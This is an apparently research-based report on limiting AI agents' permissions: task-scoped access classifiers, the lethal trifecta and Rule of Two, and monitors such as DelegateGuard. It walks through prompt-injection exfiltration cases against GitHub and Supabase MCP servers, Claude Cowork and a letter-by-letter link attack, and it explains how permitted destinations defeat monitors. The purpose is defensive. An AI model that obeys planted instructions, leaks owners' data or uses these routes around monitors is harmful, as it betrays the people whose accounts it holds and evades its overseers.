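*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, September 2026) tests the July design on 600 invented work requests from six departments of a fictional company. An AI model labeled each request with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15, and a human expert reviewed a sample of 60.

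Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The comparison included Claude Haiku 4.5, which got six worked examples but no training, and a simple statistical method based on which words appear in a request.

| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got at least one permission the task didn't need | 23% | 42% | 33% |
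| Lacked at least one permission the task needed | 21% | 11% | 43% |
| Precision | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.765 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. The small model granted fewer permissions than Haiku, so it exposed less but blocked more work.

To estimate the benefit, Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk. Compared with granting all 15 permissions for every task, the departments' fixed ceilings removed 27.9% of the total weight. Adding the classifier, which reads the task, raised this to 84.4%, so it removed about twice as much unnecessary access as the ceilings did.

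That figure overstates how well the system works, because it counts every removed permission as a gain, including those the task needed. A system that refused every permission would score 100%. With the ceiling and classifier combined, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked a permission they needed. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 16% and 32%.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that studies almost always leave out the rate of wrongly blocked work. Noyan reported this rate and, before the tests, set a standard of fewer than 10% of tasks blocked and a precision of at least 0.90. No setting of the classifier met both conditions. The strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941 but blocked 27% of tasks. The loosest blocked 16% of tasks and gave unneeded access in 41% of tasks.

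Some of these errors came from the permissions themselves. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the unneeded grants, and it covers harmless tables as well as confidential ones. Noyan also tried replacing the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of allowed cases. This reduced blocked tasks from 21% to 18% and raised precision to 0.940.

The ban on dangerous combinations had no effect while the classifier was working, because the classifier never selected a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, the ban lowered the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, measured by risk, but blocked between 6% and 31% of their legitimate tasks. Many tasks lost web access because their department could also read uploaded files, even though the tasks didn't involve any. Noyan recommends enforcing the ban only when an agent actually tries to use both permissions.

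### Is it practical at scale?

Kanchi writes that "least privilege at task granularity is not achievable at scale". Companies grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments can change every hour. No organization rewrites its access policies for each support ticket. On this view, an agent will always be able to do more than it should, so it has to respect its assignment even where nothing enforces it.

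Noyan argues that changing a human employee's permissions for every task takes other people's time, but an agent's task arrives as text that software can read. The classifier took about fourteen minutes to train on one graphics processor, and Noyan expects each decision to take milliseconds.

Noyan's argument about cost is stronger than Kanchi's. Kanchi offers no measurements for the claim about scale, and Kanchi's own enforcement program shows that a company doesn't have to rewrite its policies. The program left the agents' permissions unchanged and checked each action against the current assignment. An agent behind such a program can perform only the actions in *P* ∩ *D*, even though the service would still accept everything in *P*.

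Enforcement also works well once the permission set is right. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, recorded the requests that five small models made after reading malicious text, then submitted the same requests under both broad and narrow permissions. Of the 2,054 actions the models chose outside their tasks, 1,649 went through under broad permissions and none under narrow ones. The narrow permissions didn't block any legitimate request in that step. But Hagverdiyev had written the correct permissions for all 128 scenarios by hand.

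The remaining problem is therefore deriving the right permissions from an ordinary request, and Noyan's results support some of Kanchi's pessimism about it. A system that obstructs nearly a quarter of tasks isn't ready to run a company's agents unaided. It should do better where the assignment already exists as data, such as a ticket that names one project and one person, because the ticket gives it much more information than a request like "Sort out my week."

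Policy advice favors limits for each task. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, and least privilege is the first of the report's ten principles. The contributors recommend giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs, adjusting them as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorization for anything more. They advise developers to tie permissions to the task instead of to the agent's lasting identity, companies that deploy agents to decide when an agent must ask for authorization again, and cloud platforms to supply isolated environments.

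The contributors describe least privilege as one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement on agents, but not yet as an enforceable rule. They published in July, before Noyan's evaluation and Kanchi's experiment. Their recommendation is sensible as a general direction, but they don't specify how much legitimate work a system may block to follow it.

### When the component that reads the task is wrong or deceived

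A classifier that reads ordinary language can misinterpret it, and an attacker may have written some of the text. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if someone tampered with the task description. All 600 requests in the evaluation were legitimate, so the results don't show how often an attack would succeed.

The fixed ceiling limits the damage. In Noyan's fictional company, an agent in the legal department can't access the database, whatever the request. The ceiling protects the five-connector assistant much less, because its owner uses it for everything. If the ceiling allowed all of the owner's usual tasks, a deceived classifier could reopen all 16 leak paths between the services.

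The classifier is safer if it reads only the owner's words, before the agent has opened any mail or web pages. This works for "Move Thursday's meeting with the accountant to Friday at ten," but not for "Do what the accountant asks in her email," because the task is described only in the email. The classifier must then guess the task or read the email, and if it reads the email, the sender influences which permissions the agent gets.

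Tasks also change, and an agent may discover partway through that it needs more access. If the system asks the owner to approve it, as in MCP's step-up authorization, the owner needs a trustworthy explanation of the request. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building that explanation from facts held by the system that issues the credentials, such as the original task and the permissions requested. An attacker who controls the agent could also control any explanation the agent writes.

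Having a model write the access rules can be even less reliable. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model asked to write rules in a single step got 62.5% of the rules for denying access wrong. The faulty rules looked valid and ran without errors. In one typical mistake, a policy about "the assigned nurse" became a rule that admitted any nurse. With a calendar, the same mistake would turn permission to move one particular meeting into permission to move any meeting.

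The effect of a translation error depends on how the system handles a request that no rule covers. In Sharma and colleagues' design, the service refuses the request until the user approves it, so they expect most translation errors to cause an unnecessary question instead of an unwanted payment. The dangerous errors are those in which the service derives the wrong recipient or amount from the task, because the wrong payment then matches its rules and it doesn't ask the user for approval.

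## How far permission limits contain a hijacked agent

If an attacker's text can deceive the component that sets permissions, it can also deceive the agent. An agent that does whatever the attacker wants still has only the permissions it had before, so those permissions determine what the attacker gains. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

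### What an attacker gains from reading, writing or both

If a hijacked agent has only a Gmail connector with a read-only token, and no web browser, the attacker can make it search the whole mailbox, but the results go only into the agent's answer to the owner. The attacker can still tamper with that answer, for example by leaving out an urgent message or adding a link like the one in the Slack AI attack. If the app automatically loads images in the answer, the image request can send data out without the owner clicking anything.

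An agent with only Gmail's send scope can't read the mailbox, so the attacker's text has to reach it another way, perhaps in a document the owner pasted into the chat. The attacker can steal only the private data in the current conversation, but can email anyone in the owner's name, for example to ask the accountant to pay an invoice into a new account. Permissions to make payments or delete data also let an attacker do a lot of damage without reading anything.

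A hijacked agent is more dangerous with both read and write access than with either alone, because an attacker can combine them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward its owner's password reset emails to a stranger and then delete them. The assistant uses read access to get the reset links, and write access to send them to the attacker and hide the theft.

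### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three things that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

This kind of theft requires all three parts of the trifecta: private data, the attacker's text, and a destination for the data. The 16 leak paths counted earlier combine only the first and third. A single connector can supply all three. A mailbox holds private data and accepts messages from anyone, and an agent with the right scope can send from it.

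In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out to be generally the easiest part to remove. This makes sense for a personal assistant, which isn't much use without private data and can't handle ordinary mail if it ignores strangers. OpenAI took this approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing web requests that could carry data to an attacker, but it doesn't keep planted text from reaching the model, so an injection can still cause a wrong answer. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at elevated risk, who would accept losing some features.

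The trifecta covers only data theft, a gap Willison acknowledges. The attacker who hijacked Cline's issue sorter, for instance, used it to help install unwanted software on other people's machines. The test is also all-or-nothing. It gives the same result for an assistant that could leak a lunch appointment as for one that could leak a bank balance, and most useful assistants fail it.

### The Rule of Two

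Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
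- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session partway through, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta works through the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which a spam email tries to turn against its owner. Removing any one property stops the attack, but the costs differ greatly:

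| Property restricted | What Email-Bot may do | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail from trusted senders only, and send freely | It ignores mail from strangers |
| B | Read anything and send freely, but only in a setting without sensitive data, such as a test environment | It can't manage the real inbox |
| C | Read everything, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | The owner has to approve many messages |

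The first option also depends on trusted senders never forwarding a stranger's text and never losing control of their own accounts.

An agent can switch between these configurations during a session if the order is safe. For example, it can research a question on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any private files. Even if a web page has hijacked it by then, it can no longer send the files out.

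Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because "change state" covers attacks that the trifecta leaves out. Commenting as simonw, Willison then objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. How strong this objection is depends on how broadly B is read. An agent that can send mail in its owner's name arguably has access to a sensitive system, and so has all three properties. But Meta's example of an agent with only A and C fills in forms across the web from an isolated browser, and an attacker could use it to post spam. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against spam or an agent's own mistakes.

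The rule also counts properties within a single session, and starting a new session helps only if nothing carries over from the old one. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, an attacker's text can survive in them and be read in a later session that has access to private data.

For personal assistants, the rule's exception for supervised agents matters more than the limit itself. The five-connector assistant has all three properties, and so does Meta's own Muse when a user lets it read and send mail. Under the rule, the safety of such an agent depends on its supervision. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly approve a warning, and that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background work.

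### Two demonstrations against MCP servers

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that a single MCP server could supply the whole trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The security company connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. It then filed a malicious issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user could have done. When the account's owner asked Claude to look at the open issues, Claude read the malicious one, read the private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. The pull request listed private projects, the fictional owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

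Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

General Analysis demonstrated the second case on a Supabase database, as Willison (2025) describes. A developer asks an agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent uses a database role that is exempt from row-level security, the rules that limit which records each user can see. A ticket from an attacker leads the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message, which the attacker can read.

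| | GitHub | Supabase |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | An issue that anyone could file | A customer's support ticket |
| Private data | The owner's private repositories | A table of access tokens |
| Way out | A pull request in the public repository | A message in the attacker's own ticket |
| One limit that would have stopped it | A token that can't read the private repositories | A database account that can't write |

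Each step in both attacks used a permission that the agent already had, and the danger came from combining them. Neither attack needed a stolen password or a tampered server. Invariant Labs therefore argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server.

#### What the two companies have changed

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls to public repositories and blocking those that contain credentials such as keys. The scan would not have caught the salary or the moving plans, which look like ordinary text. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that its server now strips invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them, but attackers can still write their instructions in visible text.

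The third defense, Lockdown mode, hides content in public repositories if its author doesn't have permission to change the code, so it would probably have hidden the planted issue. But users have to turn it on, and some can't because their agents need to read what strangers write. GitHub says it makes sense to leave the mode off for jobs such as sorting issues and detecting spam.

Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces such rules, proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. An agent that had read strangers' issues in a public repository could not then open a private one. The idea is sound because it blocks that harmful combination but still allows most ordinary work.

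Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reported no known case of a customer losing data through MCP. It disputed that MCP bypasses row-level security, but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges, which had the same effect. Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands in the results, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company concluded that nobody should connect an agent directly to production data.

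Supabase now hosts an MCP server with a read-only mode, which runs queries as a database user that can't write. Supabase recommends turning it on and limiting the server to one project. Both settings are part of the server's web address. Supabase's dashboard fills them in, but a developer who copies the bare address from the setup instructions gets a server that can write and access every project.

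Read-only mode blocks the route General Analysis used to extract data. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main risk in that mode, because a hijacked agent can include private records in its answer. If the agent also has a mail connector, it can email those records to others.

### DelegateGuard's shrinking grants

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, and a helper can end up with more access than its part requires. An attacker who hijacks such a helper might exploit that access to send data to an outside destination, create another helper with broader access, or keep the helper running after the user has cancelled the task.

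Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, address all three with a reference monitor outside the model. Each agent gets a *grant*, written *G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩, with these parts:

- *h*, the holder, is the agent that may use the grant.
- *p* is the purpose, such as summarizing a contract.
- *L* is the set of data labels the agent may handle. A connector attaches these labels when it fetches data, for example to mark a text as confidential.
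- *O* is the set of permitted operations.
- *S* is the set of permitted destinations.
- *d* is the depth, which limits how many more times agents can pass the permission on.
- *r* records whether someone has revoked the grant.

When an agent proposes an action, the monitor allows it only if it passes all six parts of the authorization test:

1. The agent holds the grant.
2. The action's purpose is the same as the grant's, or part of it.
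3. The grant includes the operation.
4. The grant includes every label on the data.
5. The grant includes the destination.
6. Nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it.

An agent can give a helper only permissions that it has itself. The helper's purpose must fall within the parent agent's, and its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of the parent's. Its delegation depth must also be lower than the parent's, and an agent whose depth is zero can't delegate. Because these rules apply at every step, no chain of helpers can reach a destination outside the user's original grant.

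Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it. This matters because a helper's work may be waiting in a queue when the user cancels the task.

#### The contract example

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and that agent has a helper format the summary.

| Part of the grant | Coordinating agent | Formatting helper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarize the contract | Format the summary |
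| Data | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Destinations | The reply to the user, internal systems | The reply to the user |

The other party has planted an instruction in the contract to send certain clauses to an outside web address, and the helper follows it. The helper's request passes five of the test's six parts: it comes from the right agent, under a valid purpose, with a permitted operation and permitted data, and nobody has revoked the grant. It fails on the destination, so the monitor blocks it. The finished summary passes all six parts and goes to the user.

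If the helper instead tries to create another helper that can use the outside address, the monitor blocks the request, because the first helper can't pass on access it doesn't have. If the user cancels the job before the helper starts, it can't send even the harmless summary.

### What DelegateGuard blocked

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office workflows, covering email, calendars, contracts, code review and customer records. In each workflow, they planted instructions in three places (a tool's output, shared memory and messages between agents) to provoke each of the three kinds of violation, for a total of 45 attacks. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked them all.

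The researchers point out that any correct version of the monitor would have done the same, because each of these attacks involved a request outside the grant. Both models are small and much weaker than the commercial agents of late 2026, so the 42 and 44 are weak evidence of how often current agents obey planted text. The results do show that the monitor still works when the model almost always fails.

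In the more realistic multi-turn study, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages, saw the monitor's refusals and could revise their plan once. With DelegateGuard, 9 of 45 attacked workflows leaked data, compared with 38 of 45 without it, and the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks. In one email attack, the model repeated a forbidden request after the monitor refused it, and the monitor refused it again.

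All nine remaining leaks came from code review. The study tested each workflow with three arrangements of agents and three places for the planted text, making nine attacks per workflow. The 0.20 average therefore reflects leaks in every attack on code review and none in the other four workflows. A code-review agent has to post comments in a repository, where outsiders could read them. The grant had to include that destination, so the permission check allowed a comment revealing a secret vulnerability just as it allowed a legitimate one.

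The researchers also built 26 attacks for a tougher comparison, most of which tried to stay within the agent's grant. They compared DelegateGuard with simpler defenses:

| Defense | Attacks that leaked data (of 26) | Legitimate actions blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on which data labels may go where | 3 | 0 |
| Scan of outgoing text for the secret | 0 | 4 |
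| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

A fixed list of permitted destinations leaked no more than DelegateGuard did, but DelegateGuard blocked ten further cases that the list allowed. In five, the agent acted after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. An owner with one agent and no helpers would probably get much of the benefit from a short, well-chosen list.

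This protection depends on the original grant. When the researchers added one outside web address to it, as someone might do for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The prototype creates grants from templates for its five known workflows. For an open-ended request, some component would have to work out the grant from the user's words, and Noyan's classifier often made mistakes at a similar step. As with any gateway, the agents must also be unable to bypass the monitor.

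### Why a permitted destination can still leak

The researchers prove that this kind of monitor could not have prevented the code-review leaks. Their Proposition 1 shows that if a monitor ignores both what a message contains and how much, and permits a destination that outsiders can observe, a hijacked agent can send any secret to that destination.

The proof compares two review comments, one honest and one containing a secret. Both come from the same agent and have the same purpose, data labels, operation and destination. Since the monitor permits the honest comment and has no information that distinguishes the two, it must also permit the one with the secret.

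The same reasoning applies to ordinary permissions. Gmail's send scope doesn't restrict what a message says, so an agent allowed to email the accountant can also send the accountant something it shouldn't. Narrowing the list of allowed recipients still helps, because fewer people could receive the secret.

Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend adding a check on content sent to destinations that outsiders can observe, but their experiment shows that this is hard to do well. The scan in the table stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions, because legitimate replies to the user contained the same confidential text. The scan also had the advantage of searching for a marker that the researchers had put in the secret. Real secrets have no such marker, and an attacker can have the agent translate or reword them.

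Companies can also misjudge which destinations outsiders can observe. Willison describes three such cases from 2026, all involving products that restricted where an agent could send data:

- Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could contact only a list of approved domains. One was Anthropic's own programming interface, which accepts file uploads from any customer. The security firm PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files there with an attacker's key, so that the attacker could retrieve them.
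- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker.
- Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links in order. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

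The last attack would have been difficult to catch even by checking the content of each request, because each one revealed only one letter. A monitor would have had to examine the whole sequence of requests.

### Current injection rates

Developers also try to make models ignore planted instructions in the first place, and the published results have improved quickly. These are recent figures for models released in 2026:

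| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content, OpenAI's own tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Same | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | 2.94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios in a web browser | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 720 attempts against Claude Code in Auto mode | 0% |

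TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* attributes the OpenAI figures to an August update to the company's system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. The first two Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8, on the Gray Swan test. The last row comes from a Trajectory Labs evaluation that Anthropic commissioned and Willison reported in August. Anthropic has also described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside injection benchmark.

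Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better. The tests differ, so the figures don't show which company is ahead. The figures measure how often attacks succeeded in a test environment, not the odds of a break-in during normal use.

A model's resistance to hijacking in one setting may not carry over to another. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 hijacking attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

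### Why a low rate does not replace a limit

Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. In Gray Swan's benchmark, their success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The actual rates were lower, probably because in some scenarios nearly every attempt failed.

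Attackers can also try many targets at once. Even if the 720 failed attempts against Claude Code were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who emailed 100,000 similar assistants could hijack about 400 of them. The uncertainty is greater than this because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they may not be independent.

Published rates may also hold only until attackers adapt. According to Willison's summary, *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper whose 14 authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses against injection and jailbreaking. Most of these defenses had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers beat all 12. The defenses are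 older than the models in the table, but newer ones still need to be tested against attacks that adapt.

Willison would like more independent confirmation of the Claude Code result. One worry is an attack that looks like routine work. For example, a software project's instructions might tell an agent to use a malicious package to download files before running the tests, and the agent would have no obvious reason to refuse. Limiting which files and credentials the agent can access would still reduce what the package could steal.

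The expected loss from an attack is the probability that it succeeds multiplied by the average loss when it does. More robust models lower the probability, and tighter permissions lower the average loss. Some limits remove a loss entirely. If the bank itself enforces read-only access, a hijacker can't move money through the bank connector, however often injections succeed.

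## Giving an agent its own account

Most of the limits described so far restrict an agent that works inside its owner's accounts. An *agent account* belongs to the agent instead, and can open only what somebody has shared with it. It has its own permissions and its own entries in the log.

### Three ways for an agent to sign in

An agent that signs in as its user is *impersonating* that user. With *delegation*, the agent holds a token that names both the user and the agent. An agent with its own account signs in as itself. The choice affects what the service and its log show, what the owner can revoke separately, and whose permissions apply:

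| | Impersonation | Delegation | Agent account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service sees | The user | The user and the agent | The agent |
| Log can record | The user's name | Both names | The agent's name, but not necessarily who asked |
| Owner can revoke separately | At best, one session or app connection | The agent's permission to act for this user | The whole account |
| Permissions that apply | The user's | The user's, within the token's scope | The agent's own |

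An agent that uses a saved password or a signed-in browser impersonates its owner completely, because the service has no way to distinguish the two. An ordinary OAuth connector is slightly better because the service can identify which app holds the token, so the owner can disconnect that app and keep their own login. But the service may still record every change under the owner's name, as with the support tickets that Joe's agent closed.

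Grok Bot uses impersonation. According to xAI's *Grok Bot security*, a bot has no identity or credentials of its own and acts as the signed-in team member. xAI presents this as an advantage because a bot can never have more access than its user, a named person answers for every action, and the company has no extra machine accounts to set up and audit. The one exception is team-managed connectors, which may use shared credentials.

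Despite those advantages, a log entry with a person's name doesn't show whether the person or the bot acted. xAI offers a separate recording of bots' actions, but only to Enterprise customers, and it is off by default. Revoking access is also awkward. An administrator who shuts down the bot's computer stops its work but not its access. Revoking the user in the company's identity system ends the bot's sessions but also locks out the employee.

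When an agent posts through a user's account, other people may not be able to tell which of them wrote the message. Grok Bot's Slack connector posts under the name of the user who connected it, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*. By contrast, bot accounts on the social network X have their own handle, no password, and a label that reads "Automated by" followed by the owner's handle, according to X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API*. The developer controls the account through a token and can revoke the token without affecting anyone's personal login.

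### A token that names the user and the agent

Suppose the five-connector assistant reads the calendar through delegation. The owner signs in to the assistant's app, which receives a token. That token is meant for the app, so the calendar service should refuse it. The app therefore sends it to the authorization server and asks for a token that the calendar service will accept, a step called *token exchange*. The new token might contain these *claims*, which are statements that a service reads from a token:

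```json
{
  "sub": "owner",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example",
  "scope": "calendar:read",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

The subject, `sub`, is still the owner, so the calendar service applies the owner's permissions. The `aud` claim identifies the service that should accept the token, and `scope` limits the token to reading. The `act` claim, short for "actor", identifies the assistant. Auth0, which sells sign-in software to developers, issues these tokens. If another program handled the request earlier, Auth0 records it in a second `act` claim nested inside the first, and the chain can have up to five hops.

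The calendar service can now record that the assistant read Thursday's events on the owner's behalf. It could also apply a rule to the assistant alone, such as refusing to let it cancel meetings. But a service that reads only `sub` will treat the request as if the owner had made it.

Services can't rely on one token format, either, so a service written for one vendor's tokens would miss the agent in another's. The OAuth standard for token exchange introduced the `act` claim, but *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), a working draft at the IETF, which sets internet standards, notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. In Microsoft's tokens, `oid` identifies the user, `azp` or `appid` identifies the agent, and the value 11 in the `xms_act_fct` claim marks the actor as an agent.

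Administrators may also have trouble writing a rule for a specific agent. Conditional Access policies control whether Entra, Microsoft's identity system, issues a token. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, when an agent works on behalf of a user, administrators must assign the policy to the user, because the user is the token's subject. An administrator who wants to stop only the agent must use another method, such as withdrawing the agent's delegated permissions.

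### The assistant with its own mailbox

If the owner of the five-connector assistant gives it its own accounts wherever possible, the setup might look like this:

| Connector | New arrangement | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Its own mailbox, to which the owner forwards selected messages | Search the owner's mail |
| Calendar | Permission to edit one calendar that the owner shares | See the owner's other calendars |
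| Files | One shared folder | Open anything else |
| Chat | Membership of channels the employer chooses | Read the owner's direct messages |
| Bank | The same read-only link in the owner's name | Nothing changes |

The bank account remains the owner's, because a bank is unlikely to open one for a piece of software. But the separate mailbox prevents a hijacked assistant from using the owner's email to take over the bank account. The assistant can still request a password reset on the bank's website, but the bank sends the reset message to the owner's address, where the assistant can't read it.

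The separate mailbox protects login codes in the same way. xAI's Grok Bot has a feature that retrieves one-time codes emailed by sites, either from the user's connected Gmail or Outlook account or from a mailbox that belongs to the bots. If only the bots' mailbox is connected, a bot can get codes for services where it signed up with its own address, but not codes for the owner's accounts.

The owner loses this protection by forwarding all mail, keeping the old Gmail connector, or leaving a browser signed in to their mail. Forwarding only the accountant's messages is much safer, and a mail filter can do that automatically.

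The owner gives up a lot of convenience. The assistant can't write a daily brief about mail it never receives, notice an urgent message from someone new, or look up what the accountant wrote last year. Its replies come from an unfamiliar address, which may puzzle the accountant but also prevents a hijacker from using the owner's real address to request a payment.

The assistant still has 16 leak paths, but less data can travel along them. A hijacker could send out the contents of one folder and a few forwarded messages instead of years of files and mail. The bank balances are as exposed as before.

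### Separate names on a shared computer

All of a user's bots in Grok Bot share one cloud computer, including its files, browser sessions and command-line credentials, according to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. Giving two bots different names and jobs therefore doesn't give them separate accounts, and xAI advises users, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary."

Each bot has its own screen, so several can work in parallel, but xAI warns that the screens are not security boundaries either. If the user signs in to a website for one bot, every other bot can use the session, and all of them can use connected apps. If those rules already applied when Shane Mac's balances reached Slack, the bot with access to Slack could have read the bank data without the finance bot's help.

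Deleting a bot leaves files and browser sessions on the shared computer. The user has to sign out of each website, delete sensitive files, uninstall the connectors and revoke their access at each service.

Sharing a bot with colleagues gives them some of the owner's access. In an xAI Team Bot, every teammate's chat can use the apps, secrets and files that the owner adds. A colleague who could not open a document directly might therefore get its contents by asking the bot. xAI tells owners to add only keys and files that everyone in the group may use.

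Grok Bot separates access by user. Cursor, which runs the service's computers, gives each user a separate virtual machine. Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ* recommends a separate Cursor user for any workload that needs its own computer and credentials. Someone could therefore run a finance bot under one user and a work bot under another, and connect the bank only to the first. This would keep the bots' access separate as long as neither user signs in to the other's services.

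### Microsoft's agent identities and Windows accounts

In November 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for companies to manage AI agents, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them have their own accounts.

Microsoft supports delegation and two ways to give an agent its own access. An *agent identity* lets an agent obtain tokens as itself, for example to compile a daily report when no user is signed in. If the agent also needs a mailbox or needs to join chats, an administrator can create an *agent's user account* and link it to that identity.

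According to Microsoft, this user account can't have a password or passkey. The agent can use it only through the linked identity, so nobody can steal a password and sign in as the agent. Microsoft also bars the account from privileged administrator roles. Microsoft's May 2026 documentation also ruled out custom roles, but *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an unofficial tracker of the documentation, lists a later change that allows them.

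Under these rules, an administrator can still give an agent too much access by mistake. If the administrator adds the agent's user account to a group, the account inherits whatever the group can access. Adding it to the finance group so that it can read one budget could let it open every document that the finance department shares.

Conditional Access can block an agent that uses its own identity, but it can't require extra proof, because no person is present to supply it. It also covers only services that rely on Entra for sign-in. An agent that reaches a service with an API key bypasses these policies.

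As of May, Microsoft's audit logs did not distinguish agents from other identities by default, even when the agents had their own accounts. Actions by an agent identity appeared as those of an ordinary application, and actions by an agent's user account appeared as those of a user. An investigator could identify agents' entries by looking up their IDs or matching them with the sign-in logs, which do label agents.

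Auth0 has an early-access feature that can include an agent's ID in Auth0's own logs. Auth0 adds the ID when it issues a token, so the log entry shows that the agent obtained access but not what it then did at the service.

An administrator can cut off a Microsoft agent by deleting its identity. The linked user account can then no longer sign in, but it stays in the directory until somebody deletes it separately, so companies can accumulate leftover accounts from agents they have forgotten.

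#### Agent accounts in Windows

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which each agent running on a person's computer gets its own Windows account and works in its own session. Access given to one agent doesn't automatically extend to another, a separation that Grok Bot lacks.

The preview allowed agents much broader file access than a separate account suggests. An agent could get read and write access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later test versions asked the user first, with options to always allow access, decide each time or never allow it. Microsoft lists no read-only option, and the setting covers all six folders together, so an agent that only had to summarize a document could also get permission to change every photo in those folders.

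Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced tools, also in early preview, that let developers set narrower limits. They include sessions that run under a separate account, isolated from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Windows attributes all activity in these sessions to the agent's ID. A lighter option confines the agent's code but leaves it in the user's environment, so developers can use Microsoft's tools without giving the agent its own account.

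### The requirements in "Delegation Without Trust"

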